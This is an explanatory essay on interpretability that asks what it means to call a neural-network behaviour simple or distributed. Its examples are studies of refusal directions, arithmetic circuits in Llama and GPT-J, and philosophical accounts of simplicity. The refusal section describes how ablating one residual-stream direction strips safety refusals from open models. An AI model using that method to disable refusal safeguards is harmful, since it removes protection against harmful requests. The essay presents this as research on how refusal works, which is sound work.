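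## When is it right to call a behaviour simple or distributed?

Two researchers can agree on every measurement and still disagree about whether a behaviour is simple, because "simple" can mean that the behaviour depends on few units in a named basis, that the relevant activations have few dimensions, that a short program describes the computation, that the network has no spare copies of the mechanism, or that a single intervention removes the behaviour. Writers who call a behaviour "distributed" are usually denying one of these claims, but they often don't say which.

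The claims come apart even in two lines, where the h's are neuron activations:

y = (h₁ + h₂ + … + h₁₀₀) / 10

y = h₁ × h₂

The first output depends on all 100 neurons, so it is distributed over neurons. But it depends on only one direction, the one that weights every neuron equally, so its dimension is one. The second output depends on only two neurons, but its dimension is two. The second is therefore simpler if we count neurons but more complex if we count dimensions. Real networks have the same ambiguity. The modular-addition network used over 400 neurons but only five frequencies, and the previous-token behaviour used several heads but only two subcomponents to determine where to attend.

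Program length is a separate measure from the number of neurons or dimensions. Both formulas are short, but a network could read one neuron with 100 possible values and give an arbitrary answer for each. That behaviour uses one neuron and one dimension, yet any program for it needs a table of 100 answers.

People also call a behaviour "distributed" both when mechanisms each contribute part of a computation and when they duplicate one another. Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, describe how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One pathway estimates that the answer is near 92, another computes that it ends in 5, and both are needed to get 95. In a model with two identical sub-circuits, however, either one is enough, so neither is necessary. Queloz and Beckmann prefer the word "polyphonic" for models whose parallel mechanisms complement, duplicate or oppose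 one another, partly because "distributed" suggests a task shared among separate agents. But "polyphonic" covers even more arrangements than "distributed", so an analyst still has to say which of them a network has.

The claim that one intervention removes a behaviour is the weakest of the five. An ablation that removes a behaviour shows that the behaviour needs whatever the analyst removed, but the whole mechanism could be much larger. Similarly, unplugging a computer stops every program on it, regardless of the program's length.

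### Is refusal a single direction?

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied this behaviour in 13 open models with up to 72 billion parameters. In each model, they found one direction by subtracting the average residual-stream activation on harmless requests from the average on harmful ones. When they ablated this direction, removing the part of every activation that lay along it, the models refused far fewer harmful requests. Adding the direction to the activations made the models refuse harmless requests.

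A year later, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, used gradients to search for other directions with the same two effects. They found cones of up to five dimensions in every model they tested. A cone contains every weighted sum of a few perpendicular directions in which no weight is negative. The directions in these cones generally control refusal, though less reliably as the number of dimensions grows. The researchers conclude that several mechanisms drive refusal.

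The two results can both be true of a very simple model, although they sound contradictory. Suppose a model refuses whenever x₁ + x₂ exceeds 1.5, and a harmful request sets both to 1, for a total of 2. Removing either coordinate reduces the total to 1, and removing any direction between the two axes reduces it at least as far. Adding any of these directions raises the total. They therefore form a two-dimensional cone of refusal directions, although the decision depends on one number. The cone's dimension is the number of independent directions that are each enough to control refusal, while Arditi and colleagues' "single direction" refers to how many directions an analyst has to remove.

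Perpendicular directions can still affect each other through later layers, so Wollschläger and colleagues also looked for directions whose presence in the activations barely changes at any layer when one of the others is ablated. They found several, and in the model where they tested combinations, ablating more of them had a larger effect. This is better evidence of separate mechanisms, but it isn't conclusive, because the directions could be separate inputs to one decision. In the example, too, removing x₁ leaves x₂ unchanged, and removing both lowers the total further.

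Models also refuse for reasons other than safety, such as missing information or a question that treats the model as a person. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a direction for each of 11 categories of prompt in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In Gemma-2-9B, most pairs of directions had a cosine similarity between 0.4 and 0.6, yet adding any of the 11 made the model refuse at least 92% of prompts, whether harmful or harmless. Joad and colleagues compare this to a single control knob. Differences between the directions would hardly show when the model refuses almost everything, but Joad and colleagues report a similar trade-off at lower strengths. The directions differed more in the wording they produced. Some made the models stress that they are not human, and others made them warn about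 harm or illegality.

The directions differed more clearly under ablation. On a shared set of harmful prompts that the models normally refuse, ablating the direction from one category stopped fewer than a quarter of the refusals in 27 of 33 cases. Ablating a single direction computed from a mixture of all 11 categories stopped between 70% and 87% of them.

Simple geometry could explain this. Suppose each category's direction is c + s, where c is common to all the categories and s is specific to one, and all these parts have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other. Any two categories then have a cosine similarity of ½, in the middle of the measured range. Ablating one category's direction from another category's activation, which has the same c but a different s, removes only half of c, while ablating the average of all 11 directions removes all of it. One direction could then stop most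 refusals even though every category has its own direction. Joad and colleagues found a similar structure with SAEs, where some features recurred across categories and others were specific to a few.

Joad and colleagues found that the direction closest to Arditi and colleagues' stopped only 2% to 14% of refusals on the common set, yet they also report that ablating it made safety refusals collapse. How much a single direction can do evidently depends on the prompts used to find it and the prompts used to test it.

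The most recent study, *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (Wang, Miehling and colleagues, 2026), defines a behaviour as t-dimensional if t directions are enough both to induce and to suppress it, fewer directions do worse, and more add little. In two models, with 3 and 8 billion parameters, safety refusals were one-dimensional by this standard, and different ways of computing the direction could give about equally good control. But when a prompt told the models to refuse every request, even five directions were not enough. Ablation had little effect in Llama and made Qwen's answers incoherent.

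The failure with five directions does not prove that this kind of refusal needs six or more. Wang, Miehling and colleagues tried three ways of choosing directions, and another might have worked. They also ablated only the middle third of the layers by default, so later layers might still pick up the instruction from the prompt.

Some of the variation comes from the networks themselves. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (Labunets, 2026), a case study of a one-billion-parameter OLMo model, linked the low dimension of refusal to training examples in which refusals repeatedly open with the same words. Fine-tuning on more varied openings could spread the changes in activations over more directions and make refusal harder to remove by ablating a single direction. If so, two models can differ in the dimension of refusal because their developers trained them differently, even when the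 analyst's method stays the same.

"Refusal is a single direction" is therefore a fair summary if it means that removing one well-chosen direction stops most safety refusals in the models tested, but not if it means that only one direction has this effect or that every kind of refusal works the same way. The mechanism may or may not be small, since a direction that represents "harmful" may depend on computations in many heads and neurons.

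### Does a language model add by heuristics or by trigonometry?

The dispute about arithmetic is over program length. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) traced how Llama3-8B answers prompts such as "226 − 68 =". A circuit of a few attention heads and most of the MLP layers had a faithfulness of 0.96 under mean ablation. They then ranked the neurons in the last 16 layers by activation patching and found that, for each of the four arithmetic operations, the top 200 neurons per layer (3,200 in total) were enough for high faithfulness.

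Many of these neurons followed recognisable rules. One was active when the answer to a subtraction lay between 150 and 180, and others responded to even numbers. An automatic procedure matched 91% of the 3,200 neurons to at least one such rule, counting a match when the prompts that activated a neuron most strongly overlapped enough with those that fitted the rule. Setting all the neurons for one rule to zero cut accuracy on prompts that fitted the rule by an average of 29 percentage points from 95%, with a smaller effect on other prompts. Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the model uses "a bag of heuristics", an unordered collection of rules that each make the right answer slightly more likely.

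Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, argue for a single algorithm. They studied sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, mainly in the model GPT-J, and described the activation for a number a with nine quantities:

a, and cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

The first term grows steadily with the number, while each cosine and sine pair traces a circle, so together they form a generalised helix. The circle with T = 10 tracks the last digit, and the one with T = 2 tracks whether the number is even. To test this description, Kantamneni and Tegmark gave the model a sum with the wrong first number and replaced that number's activation. Inserting the true activation for the right number raised the score of the right answer by 8.34 logits. Inserting the nine-quantity approximation raised it by 7.21, compared with 6.13 for an approximation using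 the nine directions along which activations vary most.

"Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition" proposes that the model rotates the helices for a and b to make the helix for a + b, as the modular-addition network does with its circles. It gives good evidence that layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum and that later layers turn it into an answer. Its experiments could not isolate the trigonometric step that combines the two numbers, and the helix for the sum had less influence in Llama3.1-8B than in the other models.

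The studies disagree about whether thousands of neurons follow one short rule or many unrelated ones, but hardly about the number of units. Kantamneni and Tegmark's circuit in GPT-J has 20 attention heads, 11 MLP layers and 4,587 neurons, which are 1% of all the neurons and enough to answer 80% of prompts. Its inputs can be described with nine numbers, yet it has more neurons than the bag of heuristics.

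Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, connect the two accounts. In Llama-3.1-8B, they located the subspace that holds the sum after layer 18, then selected the 28 neurons in that layer whose output directions lay most within it. Zeroing these neurons reduced accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%. Zeroing the layer's other neurons, more than 14,000 of them, reduced it only to 86%.

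The 28 neurons fall into groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. A neuron in the period-5 group is active for every fifth value, so on its own it looks like a heuristic. But the group's outputs all lie close to one plane. Each neuron contributes an arrow in that plane, and the arrows add up to one that points to the angle for the correct sum. For 18 + 4, the period-10 group indicates that the answer ends in 2. The period-20 group narrows this to 2, 22, 42 and so on, and the longer periods help to pick out 22. The period-2 group has two neurons, and setting only those to zero made the model favour neighbouring answers of the wrong parity.

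So the accounts largely describe different levels. Nikankin and colleagues' rule "active when the first number is even" is also a wave of period 2. But the accounts do conflict over whether the mechanism is "unordered". Neurons whose arrows add up to the right angle are more organised than a collection of independent rules, and Feucht and colleagues' results support an organised mechanism for addition in this layer.

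This does not extend to all arithmetic. Nikankin and colleagues studied four operations on numbers up to 1,000. Kantamneni and Tegmark tried other tasks, and the helix did worse than the nine main directions of variation when the task was to multiply by 1.5 or to divide by 5 and drop the remainder. A bag of heuristics could still be the better description for those tasks. Nikankin and colleagues also acknowledge that people defined the types of heuristic, so the number of types may partly reflect the analysts' categories.

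### Three philosophical views of simplicity

Philosophers have long argued over whether a description can be simple in itself. In *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), Nelson Goodman called an object "grue" if it is green and examined before a certain date, or blue and not examined before then. Until that date, every green emerald we examine supports "all emeralds are grue" just as well as "all emeralds are green". "Green" looks simpler to us because we have to mention a date to define "grue", but that depends on which words we start with. Goodman also defined "bleen", with the two colours swapped. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to mention a date to define "green", as grue if examined before the date and bleen otherwise.

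A dictionary entry made for one behaviour is the interpretability researcher's version of "grue". Goodman's solution was to prefer predicates that people have often used to make successful predictions. By that standard, an analyst should prefer a dictionary that has already worked on many behaviours.

David Lewis gave an influential reply in *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983), arguing that some properties are more natural than others, whatever words we use. This reply is unusually strong for MLP neurons, because the architecture, not the analyst's vocabulary, gives them a privileged basis. But the reply does not pick out a basis for the residual stream. The architecture does not privilege one there, and in Bushnaq's hypothetical example the network reads both the animal directions and the attribute directions.

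Daniel Dennett takes a middle position in "Real Patterns" (1991). He counts a pattern in data as real if some description of the data is more efficient than listing them item by item, whether or not anyone has found it. The description can contain errors, as long as we count the corrections towards its length. For example, the 28 addition neurons have 280,000 activations on 10,000 sums. If a wave with four parameters (period, height, phase and average) described each neuron well, 112 numbers would replace most of that list. A set of rules such as "active when the sum ends in 2" could also be much shorter than the list. Both patterns would then be real. Dennett accepts this consequence, and allows that two observers can balance simplicity against error differently without either being wrong.

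A description can easily improve on a raw list, and a pattern can be real in the data without playing any part in the computation. The accurately described features that Heap and colleagues found in random networks may well pass Dennett's test, but they reveal nothing that a network learned. Interpretability should therefore also require that the description improve on rival descriptions, and that intervening on the pattern change the behaviour as the description predicts.

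Ayonrinde and Jaburi treat simplicity as one of several virtues of an explanation. The others include accuracy, success on data that the explanation was not built to fit, and unification, meaning that one explanation covers many observations. They start from a case in which two research teams analysed the same algorithmic task and gave explanations that both seemed valid but were inconsistent with each other. Simplicity alone may not settle such a case, because different measures of simplicity can rank explanations differently.

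The framework helps with the dispute about arithmetic. Feucht and colleagues trained linear probes on addition prompts to find the waves, then used the same directions to change the model's answers to questions such as "what month is six months after August?" The wave description therefore worked on tasks it was not fitted to, and it gives a single account of several of them. The bag of heuristics has the advantage of covering more operations.

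What the framework lacks is a rate of exchange between virtues. Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge that accuracy and simplicity can conflict, and suggest looking for explanations that cannot improve on one without losing some of the other. Many explanations can meet that condition at once. They also value explanations that are hard to vary, meaning that no small edit improves this score:

log(accuracy) − complexity

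Suppose an explanation has a log accuracy of −10 bits and a complexity of 30 bits, and an edited version has −25 and 10. Subtracting complexity from log accuracy gives −40 for the original and −35 for the edited version, so the edited version wins. If another language needs 20 bits for the edited version and still needs 30 for the original, the edited version's score falls to −45 and the original wins. The ranking therefore depends on the choice of language, which is Goodman's problem.

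### The form of a defensible claim

All three views allow true statements about simplicity, provided the statements specify what they are relative to. Goodman's argument is a reason to name the units. Dennett's criterion requires an analyst to state the description's errors and what it was compared with. The list of virtues adds the range of inputs on which the explanation has succeeded. A defensible claim therefore names the network, the inputs, the units, the scoring rule, the ablation, the threshold and the rival bases the analyst tried.

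Whether the claim is true can depend on these details. One direction controls refusal when the inputs are harmful requests, but five directions could not control it when the input was an instruction to refuse everything. In Gemma, changing the prompts used to compute a direction raised the share of refusals it removed from at most 14% to 81%. Sheng and Fu's experiments in Lean showed that changing the extraction rule can reverse which circuit is larger.

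Calling a behaviour distributed takes more evidence than calling it simple. One small circuit that passes a test proves that a small circuit exists. To show that a behaviour is distributed over neurons, an analyst has to rule out every small set of neurons, which current searches can rarely do in a large model. Often the analyst can claim only that a particular search found no set below a given size that passes the test. The analyst should also report whether each part does some of the computation or the parts duplicate one another, which requires ablating them separately and together.

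Consider the vague claim "Llama does addition with a simple circuit." Using Feucht and colleagues' results, we could rewrite it as follows:

When Llama-3.1-8B answers prompts of the form "a + b =" with numbers from 1 to 100, most of the MLP's contribution to accuracy in layer 18 comes from 28 of its 14,336 neurons. We scored each neuron by the share of its output direction's length that lies in a subspace trained to hold the sum, and kept the 28 that scored above 0.4. With all other layers running normally, setting these 28 to zero reduces accuracy from 95% to 24%, while setting the layer's other 14,308 neurons to zero reduces it to 86%. In a Fourier basis, the same 28 neurons form groups with six periods.

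The rewritten claim is narrower, and its weak points are easier to see. It covers one layer, so it does not conflict with a count of 3,200 neurons across 16 layers. The count of 28 depends on the cut-off of 0.4, which Feucht and colleagues think may have excluded neurons with long periods, because most of the new errors occurred when both numbers were large. The claim also does not establish that 28 is the minimum. Testing smaller subsets, and learned features from the same layer under the same ablations, would show whether the claim could be strengthened from "few neurons" to "fewer units than in any rival basis we tried".
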